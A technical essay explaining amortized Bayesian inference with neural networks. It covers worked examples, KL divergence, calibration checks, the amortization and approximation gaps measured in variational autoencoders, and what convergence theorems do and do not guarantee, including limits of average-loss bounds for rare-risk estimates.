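# How far amortized neural inference can be trusted to approximate true posteriors

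## What is amortized inference, and what would make its answers right?

Amortized inference is a technique in Bayesian statistics, which describes everything unknown by a probability distribution and revises that distribution as data come in. The revised distribution is called the posterior. Computing it is slow for most sizeable models, and the usual methods start again with each new dataset. In amortized inference, researchers train a neural network once on a very large number of simulated problems, and the network then turns any new dataset into an approximate posterior in a single pass. The name comes from bookkeeping, because the computation used in training is spread over all the later uses. Astrophysicists, particle physicists and neuroscientists use this technique with their simulators. A leading predictor for tabular data is also such a network, and some proposals for safe AI systems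 depend on one.

The accuracy of these networks is harder to establish than their speed, because people mostly use them when they cannot compute the exact posterior to check the output against. It helps to begin with a problem small enough to solve by hand.

### A coin tossed ten times

Take a coin whose probability of heads, r, is unknown. The prior is a distribution over r before any toss; a uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each value of r. For a particular run of ten tosses with 7 heads and 3 tails, it is r⁷(1 − r)³. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales:

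posterior(r) = prior(r) × likelihood(r) ÷ evidence

The evidence is the integral of prior × likelihood over all values of r, and dividing by it makes the posterior's total probability equal 1. Here the evidence is 1/1320, so the posterior density is 1320 r⁷(1 − r)³, a Beta(8,4) distribution. (With a uniform prior, h heads and t tails always give Beta(h + 1, t + 1).) The posterior peaks at 0.7 and has a mean of 8/12, or 0.667. It is still wide after ten tosses, with the middle 95 percent of its probability between 0.39 and 0.89. The probability that the coin is roughly fair, with r between 0.45 and 0.55, was 10 percent under the prior and is 13 percent under the posterior.

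The posterior predictive distribution is the Bayesian forecast of the next observation, averaged over the posterior. For the coin, that average is the posterior mean, so the forecast probability of heads is 0.667. Someone certain that r is exactly 2/3 would make the same forecast for one toss and differ only on longer runs, giving two heads in a row a probability of 0.444 instead of the exact 0.462. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, make the general point that different posteriors can produce identical predictions. A network with correct predictions may therefore still have the wrong posterior.

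Suppose we didn't know the formula. We could draw a value of r at random between 0 and 1, toss a simulated coin with that bias ten times, record the bias and the tosses, and repeat this 110,000 times. Under a uniform prior, every head count from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so about 10,000 of the coins will show 7 heads. A histogram of their biases has the shape of Beta(8,4), because a posterior is the distribution of causes among the cases that produced the same data. A network can learn that shape. It takes the tosses as input and outputs two positive numbers, a and b, that specify a Beta distribution. For each simulated coin, the loss is minus the logarithm of the density that this distribution gives to the coin's true bias. Among the coins with 7 heads, the average loss is lowest at a = 8 and b = 4. The procedure never evaluates the likelihood or applies Bayes' rule. It needs only simulated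 pairs of biases and tosses, though training might not get close to the minimum loss.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, ran a version of this at DeepMind in which the network predicts the next toss. The exact prediction after t tosses is (heads so far + 1)/(t + 2), so a perfect predictor needs to track only the numbers of heads and tails. They trained a small recurrent network of 20 memory cells on 1,000 batches of 100 ten-toss sequences, then plotted its memory states. The plot looked strikingly like the lattice of those counts in the exact solution. The resemblance is suggestive, but it doesn't measure the network's error, and Ortega and colleagues expressly leave aside the quality of the approximation. They also note that beyond ten tosses, the length used in training, accuracy depends on how well the network generalizes.

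Aswadi and colleagues got closer to the posterior itself. Their transformer was also trained on simulated coins with a uniform prior, and it outputs only predictions. They therefore had it generate a long continuation of the observed tosses, recorded the fraction of heads in the completed sequence, and repeated this many times. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, the histogram of these fractions closely followed the exact posterior, Beta(6,28). The method works only if the network's predictions don't depend on the order of the tosses, at least in the long run, and nobody can currently prove that a real trained transformer meets this condition.

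### Why exact posteriors are usually out of reach

The evidence is what makes the posterior hard to compute. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of sorting n measurements into K clusters with unknown centres. The evidence is then a sum with one term for every way of assigning measurements to clusters. That makes Kⁿ terms, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 3 clusters and 100 measurements. Scientific simulators are easy to run forward, but often nobody can write down even their likelihood. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) points out that a simulator may have thousands of hidden random variables, and computing the likelihood of an output would require summing over all of them.

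Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the evidence. It moves through the parameter space under a rule that makes the time spent in each region proportional, in the long run, to that region's posterior probability. The rule uses only ratios of prior × likelihood, so the evidence cancels. A long enough run gives exact samples, so researchers often use long runs to produce reference posteriors, the trusted answers they compare a network with when there is no formula. However, each dataset requires a slow new run, and a badly tuned chain can stay in one part of the posterior and miss the rest.

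Variational inference replaces the wandering with optimization. The analyst picks a convenient family of distributions, say all Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. "Closest" means the smallest KL divergence, a measure of difference defined below. Nobody can compute that divergence directly, since it contains the unknown evidence, but there is an identity that helps:

log evidence = ELBO + KL divergence from the candidate to the posterior

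The analyst can estimate the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The log evidence equals the ELBO plus the divergence between the candidate and the posterior. Since the log evidence does not depend on the candidate, raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. Variational inference, which fits the candidate this way, tends to be faster than MCMC, but Blei and colleagues stress that it lacks MCMC's guarantee of exactness in the limit and generally understates the posterior's variance.

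Amortized inference replaces the separate run or search for each dataset with a trained neural network. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes it as requiring a lot of computation during training and a negligible amount at each use. Deistler and colleagues say that drawing posterior samples from a trained network takes milliseconds. An analyst who doubts an MCMC result can run the chain for longer to get a better answer on the dataset at hand, but a second pass through the same network gives the same distribution.

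### Four kinds of amortized system

A variational autoencoder is a generative model, often of images, made of two networks. The decoder turns a short list of hidden numbers into an image. The encoder takes an image and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over the hidden numbers that could have produced it. This Gaussian is an approximate posterior. Training raises the ELBO averaged over all the images, so the encoder does variational inference with one shared network, whereas the classical method optimizes for each image separately. Sharing the network loses some accuracy, and researchers call this loss the amortization gap. Because the decoder trains at the same time, the posterior that the encoder approximates changes during training, and it ends up as the posterior of a learned model rather than one that a scientist wrote down.

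Neural posterior estimation applies the coin procedure to a simulator. Deistler and colleagues illustrate it by inferring the angle of a thrown ball from the distance it travelled, with noise from wind and measurement error. They simulated 1,000 throws and trained a network on the same minus-log-density loss as above, using a flexible family of densities instead of the Beta. For a distance of 13 metres, the posterior has two peaks because a low throw and a high throw can both land there, while a throw at an angle in between goes further. This is the standard example of simulation-based inference, which means inferring a simulator's parameters from simulated pairs of parameters and data.

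A prior-fitted network outputs predictions of labels rather than parameters. It is trained on synthetic datasets, each generated by first drawing a parameter from the prior, and at every position it predicts the next label from the labelled examples before it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) explains that predicting the exact posterior predictive distribution minimizes the loss. TabPFN is a prior-fitted network for tabular data whose prior is a broad mixture of synthetic processes, mainly causal models and randomly drawn neural networks. Because a prior-fitted network never explicitly represents a posterior over parameters, its user sees the total uncertainty of a forecast but not how much of it more data would remove.

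A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, suits unknowns built from pieces, such as causal diagrams made of arrows or molecules made of atoms. The network assembles an object one random step at a time, and training adjusts the step probabilities until the probability of producing each object is proportional to a score that the user supplies. If the score is prior × likelihood, the finished objects are draws from the posterior, and again the evidence never has to be computed. The basic version is trained for a single dataset, so it saves work only across draws. To amortize across datasets, the network must also take the data as input.

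### Two ways to measure the distance

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions, p and q. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) defines it as the average of log(p/q) over draws from p, which is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if the distributions are equal, and it is not symmetric. Let p be the exact posterior and q the approximation. Forward KL, KL(p‖q), averages over draws from the posterior and grows large when q gives little probability to values that are likely under the posterior. Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), averages over draws from the approximation and grows large when q gives probability to values that are very unlikely under the posterior.

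The thrown ball shows how much the direction of the KL divergence matters. If each peak holds half of the posterior probability and an approximation reproduces one peak perfectly but omits the other, its reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and its forward KL is infinite. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) shows that when a single Gaussian approximates a two-peaked target, minimizing forward KL gives one wide bell centred between the peaks, while minimizing reverse KL gives a bell on one of them. For the ball, the reverse fit would miss one peak, and the wide bell would put much of its probability on intermediate angles that could hardly have produced the throw.

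The direction of KL a system minimizes depends on what it can sample. Each simulated pair contains a parameter that is, by construction, a draw from the exact posterior for its data, so neural posterior estimation can minimize forward KL with no extra work, and a prior-fitted network does the same for predictions. Variational inference, including the autoencoder's encoder, has no such draws and uses reverse KL. According to *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025), forward objectives generally give posteriors that are too wide. Experiments in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) support this, at least for simple output families. More flexible families helped the forward-trained networks substantially but the reverse-trained ones only a little, apparently because the latter settle on one peak even when they could represent several. Forward training is not always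 cautious, however, because the tendency towards width is a property of the best fit within a limited family, and a network trained on finitely many simulations may not reach that fit.

A divergence can also be small when the approximation is badly wrong about unlikely things. If the omitted peak holds 1 percent of the probability, omitting it adds only 0.01 nats of reverse KL. Forward KL is stricter, but if an approximation gives that peak 0.01 percent, a hundredfold understatement, the forward KL is still just 0.036 nats. A low average divergence should therefore not much reassure anyone who cares mainly about a rare possibility with serious consequences.

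### Coverage and calibration

Without a reference posterior, researchers cannot compute a divergence, so they use simulations to check expected coverage instead. A credible region is a set of parameter values that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. For the coin, the interval from 0.39 to 0.89 is a 95 percent credible region. To measure expected coverage, researchers repeatedly draw a parameter from the prior, simulate data from it, use the network to compute a region, and check whether the region contains the true parameter. Expected coverage is the long-run share of regions that do. An approximate posterior is calibrated if this share equals the stated one at every level, and overconfident if it falls short.

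Suppose a network multiplies both parameters of the exact posterior, Beta(8,4), by ten and returns Beta(80,40) for 7 heads in 10 flips. The mean is still correct at 0.667, but the 95 percent interval shrinks to roughly 0.58 to 0.75, a range that has a probability of a little under one half under the exact posterior.

Exact posteriors are always calibrated when the data come from the model, but an approximation can be calibrated without being exact. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes calibration checks as necessary but not sufficient. Deistler and colleagues mention a clear example, a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior. For the coin, this network's 95 percent interval is always 0.025 to 0.975. Because the biases are drawn from that same prior, the interval contains exactly 95 percent of them, so the network is perfectly calibrated.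 The failure appears only when the cases are separated by head count. After ten heads in ten tosses, the interval has a 76 percent chance of containing the true bias, while after five heads the chance is practically 100 percent.

### Three questions about being right

Training aims to bring the network close to the exact posterior on average, and most test scores measure that average closeness. The average is over datasets that the prior and the simulator generate. A low average limits how many of these datasets can have large errors. If the average divergence is 0.01 nats, at most one simulated dataset in 100 can be off by more than 1 nat. But the average doesn't show which datasets have the large errors. A type of dataset that turns up once in 10,000 simulations can be off by 10 nats, a gross error, and add only 0.001 nats to the average.

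A scientist with one set of measurements wants to know whether the network's answer is close to the true posterior for that dataset. A network that always returns the prior passes a test of average coverage but fails to approximate that posterior. Checks for a single observation exist, but they usually need many more simulations, and some rely on additional trained networks with errors of their own.

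Even the exact posterior can be a poor guide to the world. Real coins are nearly all close to fair, and a prior that reflected this, say Beta(100,100), would turn the same 7 heads into a posterior mean of 0.51. A network that reproduces Beta(8,4) exactly has no approximation error, but its answer is still misleading for an ordinary coin. Simeone and Romano write that a posterior is valid only so far as its prior and likelihood fit the process that produced the data.

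That last problem starts in the modelling, but it can also make the network's inference inaccurate. An MCMC chain that has converged returns the posterior of the assumed model, however badly the model describes reality, so the analyst at least knows what the result represents. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that an amortized network does not guarantee this. If the assumed model cannot produce data like the real data, a situation known as misspecification, the network receives inputs unlike any in its training, and its output can deviate from the assumed model's posterior. The result may then not correspond to any Bayesian update.

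## How large is the amortization gap, and can a bigger network close it?

An amortized posterior can be wrong even when the new data look exactly like the training data. The family of distributions available to the network may contain nothing close to the exact posterior, or the network may output a poor member of that family. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) separated and measured these two errors, and most later work uses its terms.

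### Splitting the error

Take a variational autoencoder and a single image. Let q be the Gaussian that the encoder outputs for this image, and let q* be the member of the same family with the highest ELBO for it. The KL divergence from q to the exact posterior, which Cremer and colleagues call the inference gap, is the log evidence minus ELBO(q), and it splits into two terms:

approximation gap = log evidence − ELBO(q*) = KL(q*‖posterior)

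amortization gap = ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q) = KL(q‖posterior) − KL(q*‖posterior)

Suppose the exact posterior is a Gaussian over two unknowns, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unknowns have a correlation of 0.8. The encoder outputs a factorized Gaussian, the usual choice, which treats the unknowns as independent. The best factorized Gaussian has the right means, but its standard deviations are 0.6 instead of 1, and its KL divergence from the posterior is 0.51 nats. If the encoder outputs those standard deviations but puts the first mean at 0.6 instead of 0, the divergence rises to 1.01 nats. The approximation gap is then 0.51 nats and the amortization gap is 0.50. A better encoder could remove the amortization gap, but the approximation gap would remain unless the family allowed correlation.

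The log evidence cancels out of the amortization gap. Anyone who can compute the ELBO can therefore estimate this gap without a reference posterior, by optimizing q for one data point and seeing how far the ELBO rises. (The amortization error of a prior-fitted network is a different quantity, an average divergence between predictions.)

*From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) further divides the network's share into two parts. It uses "amortization gap" only for the part that arises because no setting of the encoder's weights gives the right outputs, and "optimization gap" for the part that arises because such a setting exists but training has not found it. The measurements below combine the two. If the two gaps persist, they leave a residual in the convergence of the autoencoder's training, on the order of the square root of their sum.

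### Measurements on images

Cremer and colleagues trained autoencoders with 50 hidden numbers on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and a version of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) with one bit per colour channel. They computed ELBO(q) from the encoder's output. For ELBO(q*), they ignored the encoder and optimized a mean and variance for each image, starting from the prior, until the ELBO stopped improving. This was so slow that they used only 1,000 images from each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10. For the log evidence, they computed two lower bounds by forms of importance sampling and kept the higher one. With a factorized Gaussian, the average gaps on training images, in nats, were:

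| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| CIFAR-10, one bit per channel | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |

The amortization gap made up 48 percent of the total on MNIST and 72 percent on CIFAR-10. The 52 nats on CIFAR-10 average about one nat for each of the 50 hidden numbers, roughly twice the error per unknown in the two-variable example.

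Both columns could be too low. The true inference gap may be larger because the estimate of the log evidence is a lower bound. A check on simulated images found that the uncertainty in this estimate was about 0.1 nats for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1 nat for CIFAR-10. The true amortization gap is larger than stated if the optimization for an image stopped short of the best Gaussian.

Increasing the encoder from 200 to 500 hidden units per layer reduced the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST, but most of the gap remained. *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (2018) reports that, in practice, even a powerful encoder's outputs are usually not optimal, although in theory a large enough network can approximate any continuous function.

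A more flexible family of distributions can also shrink the amortization gap. Cremer and colleagues froze a trained MNIST decoder, so that the exact posteriors could not change, and trained new encoders with no hidden layers. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats with a factorized Gaussian and 12.86 with a normalizing flow, which reshapes a Gaussian through a series of learned invertible steps. The approximation gap fell only from 1.91 to 0.43 nats, so the flow's extra parameters apparently served mainly as additional encoder capacity. When a paper credits a better result to a richer family, the improvement may actually come from a bigger network.

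The small approximation gaps may not carry over to a model that is fixed in advance, such as a scientist's simulator. The decoder, by contrast, trains along with the encoder, so it can learn a model whose posteriors are easy to approximate. Cremer and colleagues found that the approximation gap on MNIST fell from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers in the decoder to 1.63 with four.

### When no network is large enough

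Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, asked when the gap can be exactly zero. They compared two fits to the same dataset: one chooses the best distribution for each hidden variable separately, and the amortized one uses a single function to produce each distribution from the matching observation alone. The amortized fit can match the separate one only if hidden variables with equal observations always have the same best distribution.

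They proved that this holds for what they call simple hierarchical models, in which each hidden variable has its own observation and the pairs are linked only through shared parameters. It generally fails for models with any other structure, apart from trivially symmetric cases.

The condition holds in a model where each observation is the sum of a shared unknown level, a hidden quantity with a standard normal prior, and noise of variance 1. With a flat prior on the level, the best mean for each hidden quantity is half the amount by which its observation exceeds the average observation. If the observations are 1, 2 and 6, their average is 3 and the best means are −1, −0.5 and 1.5. Each mean depends on the rest of the dataset only through the average, which is the same for all three, so the function x/2 − 1.5 gives them all. The best variance is the same for every hidden quantity. Margossian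 and Blei simulated 10,000 observations from a model of this form, and a linear function matched the result of fitting each hidden quantity separately in about a tenth of the time.

A hidden Markov model fails the condition. Its hidden state changes over time, each value depending on the one before, and each observation is a noisy reading of the current state. Suppose the state's random steps and the reading noise both have variance 1, and assume nothing about the starting point. For the readings 0, 0 and 8, the exact posterior means are 1, 2 and 5. The first two means differ, even though both readings are 0, because the second reading is closer in time to the 8. A network that receives only one reading at a time must give the same estimate for both zeros, however large it is.

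Giving the network neighbouring readings reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Margossian and Blei state that for some hidden Markov models, only the entire series is enough. With the entire series as input, the gap closes trivially. The error left by a shorter input may be tiny in practice. In the random-walk example, a reading's influence falls by about 62 percent with each further step, so a window of ten readings on either side would miss very little.

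Their experiment with another time series shows how much the network's input can matter. Each hidden variable in this series depended on the previous observation. A network given only the current observation never matched the separate fit, even with 20 units per layer, but one also given the previous observation matched it with 4.

The theorem is limited in two ways. The separate fit it uses as a standard is only the best factorized approximation, which can understate the posterior's variance. The successful function, x/2 − 1.5, is also wrong for any dataset whose average is not 3, so a network meant to work on new datasets needs the average, or something equivalent, as part of its input.

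Margossian and Blei also trained the kind of model that underlies an autoencoder on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, and a network with 64 units per layer reached the same ELBO as fitting each image separately. This result is compatible with the 4.22 nats above because the comparisons differ. Cremer and colleagues held a trained decoder fixed and optimized the approximation for each image until it stopped improving. Margossian and Blei trained both methods for a set number of passes through the data and could not guarantee that either had converged. In theory, the gap can close for these models, but the image measurements show that ordinary training often leaves it open.

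Withholding inputs from an encoder can do more harm than the loss of information alone. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, studied encoders that receive only past observations although the exact posterior also depends on future ones. Such an encoder must give the same approximate posterior for all datasets that differ only in their future observations. Under reverse KL, the best shared approximation is a kind of product of the exact posteriors, so it gives very little probability to any value that one of them makes very unlikely. For two well-separated posteriors, it is a sharp peak between them, where neither has much probability. Neither a richer variational family nor a larger network removes this error, which Bayer and colleagues call the conditioning gap.

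Bayer and colleagues' simplest example has one unknown with prior variance 1 and one observation that would reduce the variance to 0.1. If the encoder doesn't receive the observation, it should return the prior, but the distribution with the highest average ELBO has mean 0 and variance 0.1, which is as narrow as the posterior given the observation. (Their paper reports an even smaller variance, apparently because it uses 0.1 both as a variance and as a standard deviation.) A network trained on forward KL would instead learn to return the prior, because forward KL is minimized by the posterior given whatever inputs the network receives.

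Even a network that receives every observation can lose information when it summarizes them. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) analyses neural processes, networks that compress a set of labelled points into a summary and predict the underlying function from it. The usual summary averages a list of features over the points, which discards information that the posterior's variance depends on. In theory, the part of the gap this causes shrinks like 1/n for n points, or like 1/n² if the network also averages products of features. In experiments, the fitted exponents were −0.81 and −1.75, so ten times as many points would cut the gap about 6-fold with the usual summary and 56-fold with the one that includes products.

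An analyst with a poor posterior therefore needs to know whether the summary or the step after it is at fault. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) introduces a diagnostic that separates these failures. According to the paper, the best network found on a realistic budget is typically only good enough, and practitioners use problem-specific fixes to remove its systematic differences from the analytic posterior.

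### Does a bigger encoder help on unseen data?

The figures above for larger encoders come from training images. On new images, the encoder has a further source of error. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) attributes it to overfitting, meaning that the encoder has learned to approximate posteriors well for the images it trained on but not for others.

Cremer and colleagues found that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in models trained on 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images, while the approximation gap was about the same on training and held-out images. They also compared a larger encoder with a smaller one that used a flow. The two models had similar log evidence on held-out images, but the larger encoder had a clearly worse ELBO. In their view, the encoder's overfitting hurt inference but not the generative model.

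Cremer and colleagues and Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) both found that a larger encoder can make inference worse on new data, but they disagree about whether it also makes the model worse. *Amortized Inference Regularization*, the 2018 paper by Shu, Bui and colleagues, found that it does. On MNIST test images, the inference gap was 8.54 nats with their ordinary encoder and 11.32 with a larger one, and the average log evidence fell from −86.93 to −87.43. Their evidence on this point is stronger because they report test-set figures with error bars, while Cremer and colleagues relied on curves from 100 held-out images.

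Shu and colleagues proposed restricting the encoder. One method adds random noise to the encoder's input during training, which forces it to give similar images similar posteriors. Another limits the size of the encoder's weights. With partial use of noise, the test-set inference gap fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats on MNIST and from 28.90 to 23.40 on a dataset of object silhouettes. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, it rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56, although the log evidence improved on all three. Part of the benefit may come from the decoder, because the training penalizes models whose posteriors a smooth encoder cannot match. As with the approximation gap, the decoder cannot adapt in this way when the model is fixed.

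Where the extra parameters go also seems to matter. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) found that adding parameters to the layers next to the hidden numbers improved generalization, while adding them to other layers hurt it. It also found that autoencoders trained on synthetic images generated by a diffusion model were better at amortized inference.

This dispute is only about networks trained repeatedly on a fixed set of images. A network trained on fresh simulations never receives the same dataset twice, so it has little opportunity to memorize answers, and there is much less reason to keep it small.

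### Paying for accuracy at run time

If one pass through the network isn't accurate enough, an obvious response is to do some of the optimization for each input. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) distinguishes fully amortized models, which map the input directly to an answer, from semi-amortized models, which can also evaluate the objective, here the ELBO, for that input.

In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) trained a network to improve the approximate posterior step by step. Inference starts from a Gaussian with a default mean and variance. The system draws a sample from this Gaussian, runs it through the decoder, and computes the gradient of the ELBO with respect to the mean and variance. The network takes this gradient and the current mean and variance and outputs new values, and the cycle repeats. Under mild assumptions, an ordinary encoder is the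 special case with one step.

Trained with 16 steps, this network reached better average ELBOs on MNIST validation images than conventional optimizers, in fewer steps, and it stayed stable over hundreds of steps. The final models improved modestly on images, where the negative log evidence on MNIST fell from 84.14 to 83.84 nats. The gain was larger on a collection of news text, where perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 323 to 285. Both scores are indirect evidence about the gap because they also depend on what the decoder learned. Marino and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation. Sixteen steps require 16 forward passes through the decoder, 16 backward passes for the gradients and 16 uses of the inference network, while an ordinary encoder needs a single pass.

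*Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* uses the output of an ordinary encoder as a first guess, then improves it with a fixed number of plain gradient ascent steps on the ELBO. Training differentiates through all of these steps, so the encoder learns to produce guesses that refine well, but training also takes more computation. According to a systematic review, *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022), the method had a smaller amortization gap than a standard autoencoder and avoided a common failure in which the approximate posterior collapses to the prior. At run time, it requires one encoder pass plus a forward and backward pass through the decoder for every gradient step.

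Another option is to leave training unchanged and run a separate optimization for each dataset, starting from the trained network's output. This adds the time the optimization takes, though a good starting point can shorten it. Margossian and Blei suggest running a few steps of this optimization as an informal test. If the ELBO rises, the network may not be flexible enough. The test can miss a problem because a difficult optimization may need many steps before the ELBO improves.

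Like a longer MCMC run, these methods let the analyst use more computation on a particular dataset. None of them reduces the approximation gap, so even a perfect refinement would leave 0.51 nats in the two-variable example. They also need to evaluate prior × likelihood and its gradient, so they can't be used with a simulator whose likelihood can't be computed. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) tries to avoid the extra run-time computation by letting the inference network's parameters vary with the input instead of optimizing iteratively.

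### One network for many models

So far, each network has served a single model. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) trained one network that receives a description of the model along with the data. The description lists the type and parameters of the prior and of the likelihood for each observation, and the network outputs a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. The network has 4.55 million parameters and was trained in under a day on one GPU, on about 12.8 million simulated problems with up to 16 unknowns and 256 observations each.

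Ko and Domke compared the network with reference posteriors from very long MCMC runs on 144 synthetic problems. A forward pass took about 15 milliseconds, and the errors were of the same order as those of the longer variational fits. The average error in the posterior mean was 0.053, on problems whose unknowns mostly have prior scales between 0.4 and 1. All of that error comes from the network rather than from the Gaussian approximation, because the network minimizes forward KL, and the best Gaussian under forward KL has exactly the posterior's mean, whatever the posterior's shape.

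The network's design also mattered. The standard version lets the descriptions of the prior and the observations exchange information before adding them up. A version that only added them had an error in the mean of 0.290, compared with 0.053 for the standard version, but it was also smaller, so size may explain some of the difference.

Within the training range, the network's 90 percent intervals contained the true values 87.5 percent of the time, which is slightly overconfident. With 320 to 400 observations, somewhat beyond the range, coverage was still 91 percent. It dropped to 57 percent with 384 to 1,024 observations and to 74 percent with 24 to 64 unknowns. Much of the drop may occur because more observations make the exact posterior narrower, so an error in the mean that was harmless before can leave the true value outside the interval.

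A separate accuracy test used 400 or 512 observations. The network took 0.02 seconds per problem, compared with 32 seconds for variational inference and 95 for MCMC, but its distance from the reference posterior was about eleven times theirs. Reweighting its samples by importance sampling reduced its error below that of both methods, in a quarter of a second. On problems with more unknowns than in training, reweighting increased the covariance error.

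Errors were also higher on new combinations of familiar priors and likelihoods. Ko and Domke trained further networks on 12 of the 16 pairings, which together included every prior and every likelihood. Errors on those 12 hardly changed, but errors on the four omitted pairings were higher. An entirely new type of likelihood, for counts, required additional training. Ko and Domke froze the main network and trained a small add-on module, which took about five GPU-hours. The 90 percent intervals on new count problems then contained the true value 90 percent of the time.

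## What do the convergence theorems prove?

The gaps measured on images are specific to particular networks, whereas a theorem can cover a whole method. According to several theorems, amortized inference converges to the exact posterior or to the best approximation available, but under assumptions that ordinary training often fails to meet.

### Why log loss has the right minimum

Take one dataset, and let p be its exact posterior and q the distribution that the network returns. The loss for a simulated parameter θ is −log q(θ), which equals −log p(θ) + log(p(θ)/q(θ)). Among the simulations that produced this dataset, the true parameters are draws from p. Averaging over them gives

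average loss = entropy of p + KL(p‖q)

The entropy of p, which is the average of −log p, doesn't depend on the network, and the KL divergence is lowest when q equals p. The full training loss averages their sum over all datasets, so it is lowest when the network returns the exact posterior for every dataset, except possibly for a set of datasets that the simulator has zero probability of producing.

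For the coin with 7 heads in ten tosses, the exact posterior, Beta(8,4), has an average loss of −0.6 nats. (The loss can be negative because a density can exceed 1.) A network that ignores the tosses and returns the uniform prior has a loss of 0, so its KL divergence from the posterior is 0.6. The overconfident Beta(80,40) does far worse than the prior, with a loss of 2.9 and a KL divergence of 3.5. With a real simulator, researchers would see the loss of 2.9 but would not know that the lowest possible value was −0.6, so they could use the loss to rank networks but not to tell how far the best one was from the posterior.

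The derivation makes three assumptions that no real training run satisfies: the loss is an average over all possible simulations, the network can represent any function from datasets to distributions, and training finds the global minimum. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka et al., 2026) proves the corresponding identity for prior-fitted networks, which is that a network's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the network's average KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive distribution. The paper calls this excess the amortization error.

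### Where the remaining error comes from

Each missing ingredient contributes its own part of the error, and Hülskamp and colleagues separate them as follows:

amortization error = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

The approximation error is the error that would remain with the best possible weights for the chosen architecture. (It is broader than the approximation gap of an autoencoder, which concerns only the family of output distributions.) The estimation error is the added error from training on a finite number of simulated datasets, M, because the weights that fit those datasets best are not quite the best weights overall. The optimization error is the further error that arises because training doesn't find even the weights that fit the M datasets best.

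The theorems give a convergence rate only for the estimation error. Classical learning theory, which Thomas Nagler applied to prior-fitted networks, predicts that this error falls in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of simulated datasets, so ten times as many datasets should leave a tenth of the error. It is also the easiest part of the total error to reduce, since simulating more datasets usually takes little compute.

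The only result on the approximation error is an existence result, the universal approximation theorem. As Shreshtth and colleagues state it, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs to within any tolerance. The theorem doesn't give the size of the network or establish whether training would find its weights.

There is no general guarantee that the optimization error will be small. According to Hülskamp and colleagues, neither a larger model nor longer training is certain to reduce it. Even so, the safety argument for Scientist AI relies on the assumption that training converges. Scientist AI is a proposal from Yoshua Bengio and the organisation LawZero for a system that predicts rather than acts.

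### What a small average allows

Suppose training went very well and the average KL divergence is 0.01 nats. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(KL/2) for each dataset. Because the square root is concave, the mean distance over datasets is at most the square root of half the mean KL, a step that *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (2024) also uses. The mean distance in this example is therefore at most √0.005, or about 0.07.

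So on average, the network's probability for any event is within 7 percentage points of the exact one. That bound is useful for a forecast near 50 percent, but for an event with a probability of 1 percent, it would permit anything from 0 to 8 percent.

An average KL divergence of 0.01 nats across datasets still allows a divergence above 1 nat on nearly 1 percent of them, the limit set by Markov's inequality, if the network is almost exact on the rest. A divergence of 1 nat is a serious error. It is equivalent to giving a Gaussian posterior the right width but placing its centre 1.4 standard deviations from the true one.

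Rare outcomes are a bigger problem. Suppose a user asks whether an action will cause harm, the exact posterior predictive probability is 1 percent, and the network reports 0.01 percent. The KL divergence on this query is only 0.036 nats, the same as when the network understates a peak of the posterior a hundredfold. If the average KL divergence is 0.01 nats, the network could make this error on 27 percent of its queries and be exact on the rest. The penalty is small because the large loss occurs only when the harm does, in one case out of 100. The network would have to report a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶ for the KL divergence on this query to reach 1 nat. A user who needs the risk to within a factor of two therefore needs a bound on the ratio of the two probabilities for the queries in question, which an average loss doesn't provide.

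### How many simulations does neural posterior estimation need?

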